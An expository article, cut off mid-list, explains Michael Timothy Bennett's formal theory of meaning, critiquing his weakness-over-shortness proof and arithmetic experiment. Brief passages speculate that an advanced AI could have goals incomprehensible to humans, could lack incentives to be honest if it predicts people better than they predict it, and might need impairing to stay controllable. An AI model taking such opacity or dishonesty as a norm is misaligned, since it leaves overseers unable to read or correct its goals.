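# How language models compute meaning, and whether their goals could be beyond human understanding

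## What it means for a machine to mean something

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, and the answers of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini usually read as though a person had written them. So people say that a model "meant" or "wants" something, much as they would of a person. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether such statements are ever literally true of a machine, and what would make them true.

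Take a model that writes "I want to help". Three separate questions arise about it:

- Do the words mean anything, coming from this source? A recorded announcement can produce the same sentence, and nobody supposes that the loudspeaker means it.
- Does the program draw, somewhere inside it, the distinction that people draw with the word "help"? It may sort cases along the same line as we do, or along a different line that happens to agree with ours in every case anyone has tried.
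- If the program pursues a goal, could we tell which one? The sentence names a goal, but the goal behind the program's behaviour might be another, perhaps one for which people have no idea at all.

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. A chess program has no words, but any spectator can recognise that it has something very like a goal. A network might separate helpful acts from harmful ones just as people do, even if the sentences it prints mean nothing. In *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* (2023), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett holds that today's language models mean nothing by what they write, but he worries about a later machine that would mean every word and that we still could not understand.

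### What a language model is

The program first cuts its text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. It then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers (Coelho Mollo and Millière, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, 2023). These numbers pass through a neural network, a stack of layers that each compute new numbers from those of the layer before. The numbers at one layer and one position in the text are the network's activations there. A mechanism called attention lets the calculation at one position draw on other positions, so the activations for "help" in "I want to help" differ from those for "help" in "the hired help". After the last layer, the program computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

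How the network turns one set of numbers into the next depends on its parameters, the adjustable weights on its connections. GPT-3, from 2020, and PaLM, from 2022, each had more than 100 billion of them. Training sets the parameters automatically, by having the network predict text. Suppose a page from the web contains the words "I want to help", and the network, having processed "I want to", gives "help" a probability of 2 per cent. Because "help" is the token that actually follows, the training procedure changes the parameters slightly to make it more probable in that context and other tokens less probable. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of words.

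Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with vectors that lie close together, without anyone entering a definition of "help". Coelho Mollo and Millière connect this with the distributional hypothesis, the idea that we can infer what a word means from the contexts in which it appears. The linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth put this idea forward in the 1950s.

After this stage, a network will continue any text in any manner, including by following an insult with a worse one, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Developers also train models on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program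 that must pass a test. When an attempt succeeds, the procedure makes the steps that led to it more likely.

Each stage of training gives a different reason why a model writes "I want to help". Many people have written such sentences, raters liked them, and they may have accompanied work that passed its tests. None of these explanations involves the model wanting anything, but that alone is little evidence that it doesn't want to help. A shop assistant also learns to say "I want to help" through imitation and approval, and may still want to help.

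### Four accounts of meaning

Much of the confusion about whether a machine can mean something comes from mixing up the question of what a sentence means with the question of which facts about its users give it that meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) illustrates the difference with an anthropologist studying table manners, who can describe which rules a community follows or ask what it is about the people that makes these rules, rather than others, their rules. People agree on what "I want to help" means in English, but they dispute whether any fact about a language model gives the sentence that meaning when the model produces it.

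For the British philosopher Paul Grice, in *Meaning* (1957), the relevant fact is the speaker's intention. A speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends that:

1. the audience will come to believe something;
2. the audience will recognise this intention;
3. the audience will form the belief because it recognises the intention.

Grice arrives at the later conditions through cases where the earlier ones are not enough. Someone who leaves B's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to suspect B, but he doesn't tell the detective anything, and the trick works only if his intention stays hidden. An open intention isn't enough either. If I show a man a photograph of his wife with a lover, the photograph will persuade him whatever he thinks I intend. If I draw the scene instead, the drawing will persuade him only if he thinks I am informing him and not just doodling,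 so I mean something by the drawing.

By this test, a model means "I want to help" only if it has intentions about what its reader will believe and how the reader will come to believe it. Grice also describes natural meaning, as when spots mean measles, though nobody means anything by them. A model's sentence could have natural meaning, as evidence of how its developers trained it, without any intention behind it. A model that fails Grice's test might still mean something by its words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists utterances that plainly mean something but do not fit his conditions, including a confession to someone who already knows, the conclusion of an argument (which the speaker wants the audience to accept on the evidence), and words used only in silent thought.

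Other philosophers begin with reference and truth. A name stands for an object, and a phrase such as "wants to help" is true of some objects and not others. Together they give a sentence its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. "I want to help" is true if whatever "I" stands for wants to help. When a model produces that sentence, "I" might stand for the trained network, one running copy of it, or a character in the text. Two descriptions can also pick out the same things but differ in meaning. The philosopher W. V. Quine asks us to assume that the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys. Even then, someone can know that an animal has a heart without having any opinion about its kidneys. Similarly, a distinction in a network that picks out all the helpful answers tried so far might really be a distinction between answers that please raters and answers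 that do not.

On a third view, a word's meaning is its conceptual role, the part it plays in inferences with other words. The closest theories in the encyclopedia's survey are those about rules of use. Paul Horwich, who holds one such theory, explains "and" by our disposition to move from two sentences to their conjunction and back. For "want", the role would include the step from "I want to help" to "I will help if I can and nothing matters more". A model that handles such steps correctly has at least part of what this view requires. But Horwich explains "red" by our disposition to accept "that is red" when we have the visual experience that red surfaces normally cause, and skill with sentences can't provide that experience.

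The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce divided signification into three parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* illustrates with a molehill on a lawn. The molehill is the sign, and the mole is the object, which Bennett calls the referent. The interpretant is the understanding that the sign produces in whoever reads it, and without an interpretant nothing signifies anything. Bennett's example is the word "pain", the experience of pain, and whatever links the two and so determines the word's effect on the organism. He proposes that a goal can link them, because what an organism pursues determines how a situation affects it. Unlike Grice's account, Peirce's doesn't require anyone to intend the sign, since a gardener can learn from a molehill that there is a mole even though the mole meant nothing by it. So "I want to help" can work as a sign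 for the person who reads it whether or not the model meant anything, though the reader may take it as a sign of the wrong thing.

### The grounding problem

On any account of meaning, something has to connect words to the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this problem its standard form in 1990, with an example that Coelho Mollo and Millière retell. A learner who knows no language has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Looking up a string of characters leads only to more characters, and never to a horse or a river. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it is about, beyond its connections to other symbols.

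Harnad was criticizing the artificial intelligence of his day, which ran on symbols and hand-written rules. A well-known example is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. A user could type "Pick up a big red block" and SHRDLU would do so in a small simulated world. The word "block" corresponded to simulated blocks because Winograd had programmed it to. Harnad considered the meaning in such a system extrinsic, because it exists only if people interpret the symbols. He wanted to know how a system could have meaning of its own. This question is narrower than whether the system understands anything, which John Searle's Chinese Room argument had addressed ten years earlier.

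A language model computes with vectors, which are less arbitrary than SHRDLU's symbols because patterns of use have shaped them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that vectors still face a version of the same difficulty, which they call the vector grounding problem. The vector for "help" may lie near the vector for "assist", but that records a relation between two words, and a model trained only on text has learned from nothing except words.

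They also point out that people use "grounding" for at least five things, including links to the senses and links to a conversation partner. They argue that the kind that matters here is referential grounding, the connection between an internal state and the thing in the world that it is about. They think a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this connection, and that some models already have it, especially those trained on human feedback. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) also counts current models as machines of meaning, and attributes much of the disappointment with them to misconceptions about meaning. Kennington (2026) is more cautious in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, arguing that we cannot assume a model captures the meaning of a word in the way people do, and that this should affect what we ask models to do.

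### Where the "incomprehensible horrors" come from

The worry about unreadable goals started with extraterrestrials. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the high probability many people assign to life elsewhere and the absence of any sign of it. In a short note, *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence*, Bennett (2021) asks why we might have missed another intelligence in our region of space if one were sending out radio signals without trying to reach us or to hide.

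His first answer relies on a theory that we work out what others mean by assuming they see the world as we do and asking what goal would make us act as they do. This works between creatures with similar experiences and compulsions, such as hunger and pain. Different things would matter to an intelligence with different compulsions. We might misread its signals or take them for the product of something mindless. We might also fail to notice them, because people tend to filter out whatever has no bearing on their own needs.

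The other answer concerns compression, which rewrites a message in fewer symbols by removing patterns. A message compressed as far as possible has no patterns left to remove, so anyone who cannot decode it will find it hard to tell from random noise. An advanced civilisation that wanted to save on transmission might send only messages like this.

Bennett then applies both answers to artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Such a machine might have compulsions unlike ours. He argues that it would also favour highly compressed representations of the world, because these tend to predict new cases better, so its reasons could be as unreadable as a compressed signal. He concludes that people might have to give the machine human-like senses and compulsions, and even deliberately impair its thinking, to communicate with it and control it.

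The argument from compulsions seems the stronger of the two. An eavesdropper who lacks the decoder can't understand a compressed message, but a short rule need not be hard to understand. Bennett's own example of a compact representation is the straight line through two points, which is easier to understand than any of the infinitely many more complicated curves through them.

The 2023 paper keeps the argument from compulsions but does not use compression to explain why we might fail to understand a machine. The word "horrors" appears only in its title. Most of the paper develops a mathematical theory of meaning, and only one paragraph, shortly before the conclusion, discusses the possibility that we might not understand what a machine means. Bennett thinks a machine would need human-like feelings to mean anything. If engineers tried to give it those feelings and got the balance slightly wrong,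 he suggests, the result could be an organism, not necessarily hostile, that means what it says but whose meanings are "partially or utterly incomprehensible to us".

Bennett describes two ways we could fail to understand such a machine, the second worse than the first. If its preferences differ entirely from ours, we may attribute the wrong goal to it, or several unrelated goals, or not realise that an agent is causing the events that affect us. Better evidence might correct some of these mistakes. But Bennett also allows that the machine's goal could consist of distinctions that human bodies and brains cannot register. In that case the machine might be sincere when it says "I want to help", but we could not learn what it counts as help, however much we observed it.

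## A formal theory of meaning built from tasks

To understand the idea of a goal made of distinctions that human bodies cannot register, we first need to know what it means to register a distinction. Bennett defines this, then uses it to define goals, symbols and meaning, with no mathematics more advanced than sets. The example of a hare hearing a noise can illustrate every step.

### States, facts and statements

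The theory starts from a set Φ of states, one of which is the present state. A state is the whole of reality at some point, for instance at one moment. The theory assumes nothing about what a state contains.

A declarative program is a function f : Φ → {true, false}. It is a possible fact, such as "there is a rustle", that is true in some states and false in others. It doesn't run like an ordinary program. The set of all such facts, P, contains far more than any creature could notice.

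A vocabulary v is a finite subset of P containing the facts that one creature's brain, body and immediate surroundings can register. Suppose the hare's vocabulary has four facts: rustle, crack, flee and graze. A real hare would have far more. Foxes are not among the four, so this hare can't have a symbol for foxes, though a rustle may still make it run.

A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all hold together. In symbols, L = {l ⊆ v : for some φ ∈ Φ, p(φ) = true for every p ∈ l}. If the hare never hears both sounds at once, and cannot flee and graze at once, it has nine statements. Four contain a single fact, four pair a sound with an action, and the last is the empty statement, which contains no facts.

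In this sense, the statement {rustle, flee} is the rustle in the hare's ears and the running of its legs, not a sentence about them. Bennett chose this starting point to avoid the symbol grounding problem, and it does avoid it, because the statement is the fact itself. But a word is separate from what it refers to, as the sound of the word "fox" is not a fox, so he needs tasks to account for words.

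The extension of a statement a is the set of all statements that contain a, including a itself, written Z(a) = {b ∈ L : a ⊆ b}. For example, Z({rustle}) has three members: {rustle}, {rustle, flee} and {rustle, graze}. These are the ways the hare's situation can continue once there is a rustle. The extension of a set of statements is the union of its members' extensions.

### Tasks and the rules that solve them

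A task is a triple ⟨S, D, M⟩:

- S ⊂ L contains the situations in which the creature has to decide something.
- D ⊆ Z(S) contains the correct decisions, out of all the ways in which those situations can continue.
- M = {l ∈ L : Z(S) ∩ Z(l) = D} contains the rules that pick out the correct decisions. Bennett calls them models, but "rule" avoids confusion with language models.

Suppose the hare ought to flee when it hears a rustle. Then S is {{rustle}} and D is {{rustle, flee}}. Two statements qualify as rules, {flee} and {rustle, flee}. The first qualifies because {rustle, flee} is the only continuation of a rustle that contains fleeing. The equals sign in the definition of M means that a rule must allow every correct decision and exclude every wrong one. {rustle} does not qualify, because it also allows the hare to graze.

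The hare attempts the task with a rule h by starting from a situation s and picking a decision that is in both Z(s) and Z(h). It succeeds if that decision is in D. The definition does not specify what makes a decision correct. In chess, the correct decisions might be the sequences of moves that win the game for one player.

A statement is a list of facts that hold together, so it cannot express "if" or "or". If rustles are dangerous and cracks are harmless, the hare should flee when it hears a rustle and keep grazing when it hears a crack. A rule for both cases would have to be part of both {rustle, flee} and {crack, graze}, but the only such statement is the empty one, which permits everything. The hare needs a fifth fact in its vocabulary, one that holds exactly when it is responding correctly to the sound. In his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) accepts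 this. He answers the objection that the theory can't handle several categories at once by adding a fact that distinguishes them, a remedy he credits to Gabriel Simmons. What a creature can learn therefore depends heavily on what its vocabulary already contains.

A symbol is a task whose components correspond to Peirce's three parts of a symbol. Each situation in S is a sign, each rule in M is an interpretant, and each correct decision in D is the sign's effect on whoever perceives it, which may include the referent. For the hare, the rustle is the sign, {flee} is the interpretant, and the effect is hearing the rustle and running.

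Tasks can also contain smaller tasks. A task α is a child of ω, written α ⊏ ω, if S(α) ⊂ S(ω) and D(α) ⊆ D(ω), and ω is then its parent. "Flee from rustles" is a child of "flee from rustles and cracks". In this theory, learning means getting from a child to a parent. A hare that has met only rustles has to find a rule that will still work for cracks. The rule {flee} works, but {rustle, flee} fails because it permits nothing when the sound is a crack.

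### What a noise means to a hare

An organism is a list of five things, ⟨v, e, s, n, f⟩:

- v is its vocabulary.
- e is its set of experiences. Take the task whose situations are all those in which the organism has ever decided anything, and whose correct decisions are whatever it decided. Every child of that task is an experience.
- s is its symbol system, which contains every task that shares at least one rule with an experience.
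- n : s → ℕ gives its preferences, a number for each symbol.
- f gives its feelings. It assigns to each symbol some statement of the organism's own, such as a reward or a pain.

Suppose the hare's past experiences include fleeing from one rustle and grazing through another. The rule {flee} fits the first experience and {graze} fits the second. The hare's symbol system therefore includes "flee from rustles and cracks" and "graze through rustles and cracks", although it has never heard a crack. When a twig cracks, the hare interprets the sound in five steps.

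1. The situation at hand, {crack}, signifies a symbol if it is one of that symbol's situations.
2. All the symbols that the crack signifies form a set. Both of those just named are in it.
3. If the set is not empty, the crack means something to the hare, because the hare can ascribe feelings to the symbols in it.
4. The hare uses the symbol that it most prefers. Say that this is "flee from rustles and cracks".
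5. It makes a decision that fits both the situation and a rule of the chosen symbol. Only {crack, flee} does, so it runs.

So a sound the hare has never heard can mean something to it if one of its old rules extends to the new case. Bennett leaves aside what an organism does with a sign that means nothing to it.

Bennett derives goals from feelings. A goal is an "ought", and Hume argued that no "ought" follows from a description of what is the case, so goals need another source. Natural selection shaped the feelings, and an organism develops preferences as it experiences them, much as a reward shapes behaviour in reinforcement learning.

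Feelings play almost no role in the five steps, though. The function f covers every symbol in the system, so the third step succeeds whenever the second finds a symbol, and the fourth step uses only preferences. The definition also gives no test for whether a statement is a feeling or just another state of the body. Bennett allows that a reward function could stand in for feelings if we set aside what they are like from the inside, though he thinks human-like feelings would be much harder to simulate. A machine with a history, a ranking of its symbols and a reward attached to each could go through all five steps, so denying that it means anything would take a separate argument.

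The definition of experience also counts everything the hare has ever done as correct, including its mistakes. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) changes this by defining correct decisions as those with which the organism remains fit by the standard of natural selection. Its formal description of an organism has four entries: a vocabulary, fit behaviour, the rules the organism knows (both inborn reflexes and learned rules) and its preferences. Feelings no longer have a separate entry. A situation still means something if it signifies at least one symbol, which the paper explains as some value compelling the organism to act.

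### Weak rules and short rules

After its first rustle, the hare could adopt either {flee} or {rustle, flee}, since both fit everything it has seen. A rule's weakness is the size of its extension, |Z(l)|. {flee} appears in three of the hare's statements and {rustle, flee} in only one, so {flee} is the weaker rule. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) argues that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary", because the weakest rule that fits the known cases is the most likely to work in new ones.

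The usual advice, following Ockham's razor, is to prefer the shortest rule. Bennett leaned that way in a 2021 note that argued for compressed representations. He recalls in his thesis that he at first expected weakness and simplicity to be the same thing, and that his experiments astonished him.

For the hare they do amount to the same thing, since {flee} is both shorter and weaker. Leaving a fact out of a rule always makes it shorter and never makes it less weak. The two preferences can only conflict when neither rule contains the other. To show such a conflict, Bennett takes a vocabulary of eleven facts, labelled with letters, and lists six statements:

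1. {a, b, c, d, j, k, z}
2. {b, c, d, e, k}
3. {a, c, d, f, j}
4. {b, d, e, g, j, k, z}
5. {a, c, f, h, j, k}
6. {e, f, g, h, j, k}

By his definition, every part of these six statements would also be a statement, but he counts only the six. The situations are {a, b} and {b, e}. Statement 1 contains the first situation, and statements 2 and 4 contain the second, so these three are the possible decisions. Statements 1 and 4 are correct, and 2 is wrong.

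The rule {z} contains one fact and appears only in statements 1 and 4, so its weakness is two. The rule {j, k} contains two facts and appears in statements 1, 4, 5 and 6, so its weakness is four. Both rules allow the correct decisions and exclude statement 2. Someone who wants the shortest rule would therefore choose {z}, while someone who wants the weakest would choose {j, k}.

The example contains an error. {j} alone is also a rule, because it appears in statements 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 but not in 2. Its weakness is five, more than that of {j, k}, and it is as short as {z}, so the weakest rule is also one of the shortest. The 2024 paper and the thesis both repeat the example unchanged. Adding a seventh statement, {b, c, d, e, j}, and counting it as a wrong decision would fix the example. {j} would then allow that wrong decision, {z} would be the only rule with a single fact, and {j, k} would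 be the weakest rule. So the two preferences can conflict under Bennett's way of counting.

Bennett's more general objection to shortness is that it depends on the language, since any rule becomes short if the vocabulary has a single fact for it. He proves in the thesis that with no limit on the vocabulary, every rule has an equivalent containing just one fact, so length is uninformative. He argues that short explanations still often turn out well because bodies are finite and can hold only finite vocabularies, and natural selection favours bodies in which the widely useful rules take short forms. He proves that shortness can correlate with weakness in a finite vocabulary. His claim that evolution has produced such vocabularies is a plausible conjecture.

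Weakness depends on the vocabulary too. If the hare's ears could tell ten kinds of crack apart, {flee} would appear in twelve statements instead of three, even though the hare would behave as before. Bennett accepts that a creature's vocabulary limits how weak its rules can be, but he still regards weakness as a fact about what a rule does and length as a fact about how someone writes it down.

### The arithmetic experiment

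Bennett compared the two preferences on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer. For example, 10110101 could stand for 2 + 3 = 5. Each operation had sixteen strings, one for each possible four-bit input. The program deleted the bit at the same position in all sixteen strings, and the task was to restore the missing bits.

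In each trial it drew between 4 and 14 of the complete strings at random as examples, and found both a weakest rule and a shortest rule that fitted them. It then used each rule to fill in all sixteen. A rule generalised only if the strings it produced were exactly the right ones, with none missing and none added. There were between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples, with fewer trials at the larger numbers because those took longer. The reported rates of generalisation were:

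| Examples given | Addition, weakest rule | Addition, shortest rule | Multiplication, weakest rule | Multiplication, shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 14 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

With 14 examples, the difference is far larger than the margins of error, which were about 0.1 for addition and 0.05 to 0.06 for multiplication. With 6 examples of addition, there is no real difference. Even with 14 examples, which leave only two of the sixteen strings unseen, the weakest rule failed on about a third of the addition trials.

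Bennett also measured what share of the correct strings each rule recovered. With six examples of addition, the weakest rules recovered 0.75 of them on average and the shortest 0.48. The six examples alone account for 0.38, so the weakest rules found about six of the ten unseen strings and the shortest fewer than two. This second measure doesn't count the wrong strings a rule also accepts, so it favors permissive rules.

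Bennett summarises the results by saying that weak rules generalised at 110 to 500 per cent of the rate of short ones. Both ends of that range come from the table row for 6 examples, where the rates were 0.11 against 0.10 and 0.05 against 0.01. A later survey, *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025), describes this as an improvement of 110 to 500 per cent, which is a larger claim, since 0.11 is only 10 per cent higher than 0.10. The thesis also states that weak rules help most when examples are fewest, but for addition the table shows the reverse, with the ratio rising from 1.1 to about 2.8 as the number of examples increases.

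Bennett cites as further support the Apperception Engine, a DeepMind program that learns the rules behind sequences and generalises well. The program is limited to rules that hold universally, and he thinks it succeeds because such rules are weak. This is his interpretation of someone else's result, and nobody tested it by varying the weakness of the rules.

### What the proof counts

The experiment covers two operations on tiny numbers. The general claim rests on a proof that assumes every possible task is equally likely.

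Take the hare that knows it should flee from rustles. Both of its rules permit exactly the same thing when there is a rustle, so any difference in weakness must lie elsewhere. Let N be the set of statements outside the extension of the known situations. For a rule h, the proof gives the probability of generalising to an unknown parent task as

2^|N ∩ Z(h)| / 2^|N|

For the hare, N has six members. {flee} appears in two of them and {rustle, flee} in none, so the formula gives 4/64 for the first rule and 1/64 for the second. The weaker rule seems four times as likely to generalise.

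The top line counts every set of further decisions that lies wholly inside the extension of h, treating each as a task that h would solve. This ensures only that h includes the correct decisions, but the definition of a rule also requires h to exclude the wrong ones.

The difference matters once the hare has to deal with cracks. A crack can continue in three ways: {crack}, {crack, flee} and {crack, graze}. Any combination of these, including none, might be correct, so there are eight possible tasks, assuming the hare was right about rustles. If a rule only has to allow the correct decisions, {flee} succeeds in two of the eight and {rustle, flee} in one. If it must also exclude the wrong ones, each succeeds in one of the eight, {flee} where fleeing is the only correct decision and {rustle, flee} where no decision is correct.

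The tie holds in general because, once the situations are fixed, a rule permits one set of decisions in them and solves the task only if that set is the correct one. Each rule that fits the known cases therefore solves exactly one parent task for each possible set of situations. If all tasks are equally likely, all these rules are equally likely to generalise, and choosing the weakest is no better or worse than choosing any other. If every assignment of right answers to new situations is equally likely, the old situations carry no information about the new ones, so no way of choosing among rules could help.

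The problem is most extreme in Bennett's formula for a creature with no examples, which gives the probability that a rule h is right as 2^|Z(h)| / 2^|L|. Every statement contains the empty one, so for the empty rule Z(h) is all of L and the probability is 1. Bennett takes this to mean that someone with no information should assume nothing. Taken literally, though, the formula implies that the empty rule, which permits every decision, is certain to solve every task, when by the definition it solves only tasks in which no decision is wrong.

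Part of the claim survives if we assume that every situation has at least one correct decision. This removes the task in which nothing is correct after a crack. Of the seven tasks that remain, {flee} solves one and {rustle, flee} solves none. A rule is useful in a new situation only if it permits something there, and weak rules tend to reach more situations. But among rules that do permit something, permitting more brings no advantage. The experiment fits this reading quite well, since the short rules mostly failed to reach the unseen strings. It also counted only exact matches as generalisation, so the advantage it found for weak rules is real. That advantage presumably comes from the regularity of arithmetic, which a uniform distribution over tasks would not have.

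Bennett argues informally that a less specific statement is more likely to be true because it contradicts fewer possibilities. This is right about statements, since "something made a noise" is more likely than "a fox made a noise". But a rule for acting must be true and also determine whether the hare should run.

In the thesis he defends the uniform distribution by arguing that anything else would be an unnecessary assumption. He also compares his result with the idea that fewer and fewer explanations fit as data accumulate, until only one is left. He thinks one can save the effort by choosing the weakest explanation at the start. But more data can also eliminate the weakest explanation, by revealing that it permits something wrong.

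The version of the proof in *Why Is Anything Conscious?* has several new steps. In a footnote, Bennett and colleagues thank Nora Belrose for pointing out that Bennett had miscounted the tasks, an error they call significant and say is now corrected. They introduce the "policy task" of a rule, the broadest task whose correct decisions are everything the rule permits. They argue that the unknown parent must be the policy task of some rule or a child of such a task, and that a rule correct for a task is also correct for that task's children. From this they conclude that the best rule is the one whose policy task has the most children. They also count two tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct decisions, even if their situations differ.

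The final formula is the same as before, and the new steps do not supply the missing requirement. A rule that is correct for a parent task may not be correct for its child. Suppose the hare may flee or graze when it hears a crack in the parent task, but only fleeing is correct in the child. The definition allows this, since the child's correct decisions need only be some of the parent's. A rule that permits both responses is then correct for the parent but not for the child. The proof also counts tasks as equivalent, which brings back the old problem in another way. If {rustle, flee} is the only correct decision, {flee} solves the task when rustles are the only situation but fails when cracks are added, yet the proof treats the two tasks as one. The thesis keeps this argument with small changes.

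A later paper, *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (2026), takes its formal apparatus from Stack Theory, Bennett's name for the wider theory around these definitions. It makes the more careful claim that the probability of a rule being compatible with future demands grows with the rule's extension, assuming that every unseen context demands something. "Compatibility" seems to be the right word for what the original proof counts. A weak rule is less likely to rule out the correct decision in advance, which helps a creature that has some other way to choose among the decisions left open.

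### Weakness in neural networks

None of this work measured weakness in a language model. In 2023, Bennett suggested that language models may fabricate and contradict themselves because training reduces their prediction error without selecting for weak rules. He also wondered whether optimising for weakness might cause grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training examples. He left both ideas to future research.

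He argues that the principle carries over to networks because they run on finite digital machines. One could describe a network's activations for a given input as a finite set of facts, in a vocabulary fixed by its architecture. The practical obstacle is size. The arithmetic experiment had only 256 states, so a program could work out a rule's whole extension. No one could list any extension in a network with billions of parameters, so a test would have to estimate it.

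No direct test in a large network appears to have been published. *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* considers a closely related question, whether a system that draws more samples ends up with a larger extension. It treats this as an empirical question and acknowledges that the experiments it cites, by Gladstone and colleagues, "do not measure freedom directly".

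## How one agent infers what another means, and when it cannot

So far the hare has dealt only with noises. To mean something, a creature needs an audience that can work out what the creature is trying to do. Bennett gives a rule for inferring this. He worries about a machine whose meanings we could not grasp because the rule would lead us to the wrong goal or to none.

### The rule for ascribing intent

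Ascribing intent means inferring from an agent's behaviour what goal it is pursuing. Bennett starts with cases where one organism affects another, meaning that it causes the other to decide differently than it otherwise would have. Suppose a young hare is grazing when an old hare thumps the ground with its hind foot, and the young one runs. Without the thump, it would have kept grazing. The old hare may thump again, so the young one benefits from knowing what the thump was for.

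The observer puts itself in the other agent's place and takes three steps:

1. It collects every goal that would explain how the other agent affected it.
2. It keeps those that it would most prefer in the other agent's place.
3. From these it chooses the weakest.

To write this down, let ζ be the observer's experience of being affected, which is a small task. For the young hare, the situation is {thump} and the decision is {thump, flee}. Let n be the observer's own preferences, and M(ζ) the rules that solve ζ. The goal that the observer ascribes, γ, is then

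γ ∈ argmax |Z(α)| over α ∈ K, where K = argmax n(α) over α ∈ Γ, and Γ = {ω : M(ζ) ∩ M(ω) ≠ ∅}

"Argmax" selects the highest-scoring members of a set. Γ contains the candidate goals, which are all the tasks that share at least one rule with the experience.

Give the young hare four facts: thump, rustle, flee and graze. With the same restrictions as before, it again has nine statements. Two rules solve ζ, {flee} and {thump, flee}. The candidates for what the old hare wants include:

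- "run when I thump", with one correct decision, {thump, flee};
- "run from thumps and rustles", with two, {thump, flee} and {rustle, flee};
- "run whatever happens", with three, since three statements contain fleeing.

If the young hare judged by weakness alone, it could conclude that the old hare wants it to run whatever happens, because no candidate goal has more correct decisions. The preference step prevents this, because in the old hare's place the young one would not want to keep a neighbour running until it starved. Suppose it would value the other two goals equally, and above everything else. It then keeps those two and chooses the weaker, "run from thumps and rustles", so it takes the thump as a warning.

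The observer's preferences mostly decide which goal it infers. Weakness only separates goals that the observer values exactly equally, so an observer that gives every goal a different number never reaches the third step with more than one candidate. In his thesis, Bennett describes preferences as a total order, which strictly speaking allows no ties, and his definition of meaning there leaves the formula out. The proof that weak rules generalise best does not hold up, but this matters little here because the inference depends so little on weakness.

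There is also a slip in the notation. The 2023 paper defines the weakness of a symbol α as |D(α)|, the number of its correct decisions, but the intent rule maximises |Z(α)|. Bennett defines Z only for statements and sets of statements, whereas a goal has three parts (situations, correct decisions and rules), so a reader has to guess what to count. For the hare, the three most obvious guesses give these numbers:

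| Goal | Correct decisions | All possible decisions in its situations | Statements containing one of its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run when I thump | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Run from thumps and rustles | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Run whatever happens | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Counting correct decisions seems the best reading because it matches the paper's definition of weakness. The last column gives a three-way tie, so the observer could not use it to choose a goal. The middle column gives the right order here, but it also counts wrong decisions. For example, if a goal made running from a thump correct and every response to a rustle wrong, it would have only one correct decision but would still score 6, the same as the warning. If we count correct decisions, the observer prefers the goal that the other agent could satisfy in the most ways.

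### From manipulation to meaning

Now give both hares a fuller vocabulary, with facts for clover and for rivals. Bennett thinks that meaning develops out of their attempts to use each other:

1. The young hare works out what the old one wants, so that it can plan ahead.
2. It realises that it can also influence the old hare. It thumps when there is no danger, and gets the clover to itself.
3. The old hare can do the same. Each now has to consider what the other is up to when it thumps, and how its own thumps will look.
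4. If each can tell an honest thump from a false one, false thumps stop working. Honest thumps still work, so each hare does best by actually intending to warn the other.

Bennett compares the last step to an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating in any single round, though both do better if both cooperate. Repetition gives them a reason to cooperate, because a player who cheats can expect the other to cheat in return. They cooperate only as far as they share a goal, so two dogs may hunt together and still compete for a mate. When such exchanges continue long enough in a population, signals that serve the same purpose for everyone spread, and Bennett suggests that language began as conventions of this kind.

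The argument depends on each side being able to predict the other. In the thesis, Bennett points out that the abilities we use to make ourselves understood also let us lie, and that honesty is the better strategy only when both parties predict each other accurately. If a machine could predict us but we could not understand its goal, it would lack the incentive that, on this account, made communication honest.

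Bennett uses these pieces to restate Grice's definition. An organism k means α by doing something that affects o if k intends o to interpret the situation with a symbol roughly equivalent to α. Grice's other two conditions still apply, and the intent rule is one way for o to recognise what k intends.

Two symbols are roughly equivalent if the feelings, experiences and preferences that go with them are "in some sense the same" for both organisms. This definition needs a measure of similarity and a threshold, and Bennett supplies neither. The thesis instead describes roughly equivalent symbols as ones that result in similar behaviour, which is a much easier test for a machine to pass.

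The thesis also describes how much Alice must predict if she wants Bob to understand her. She has to recognise Bob and predict him, and she has to know which events she caused herself. Bennett calls the latter ability a first-order self, and thinks a fly has one, because a fly that could not tell its own movement from the room's would soon die. Alice also has to predict how Bob sees her, which is a second-order self, and what he believes she thinks of him. Without these abilities, she could not choose words that would lead him to the thought she has in mind.

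Some people saw signs of this ability in chatbots before Bennett's paper appeared. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Noema's *The Model Is The Message* rejected his conclusion but suggested that LaMDA might have shown real intelligence by modelling itself according to how it thought Lemoine saw it. If that description is right, LaMDA had something like a second-order self. But a transcript can't establish that the description is right, because a program that continues text in the style of a person aware of an audience would produce the same lines.

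### What understanding requires

Bennett lists five conditions for one organism to comprehend what another means:

1. The organisms can affect one another.
2. They have similar feelings.
3. They have similar experiences, so that their symbol systems contain roughly equivalent symbols.
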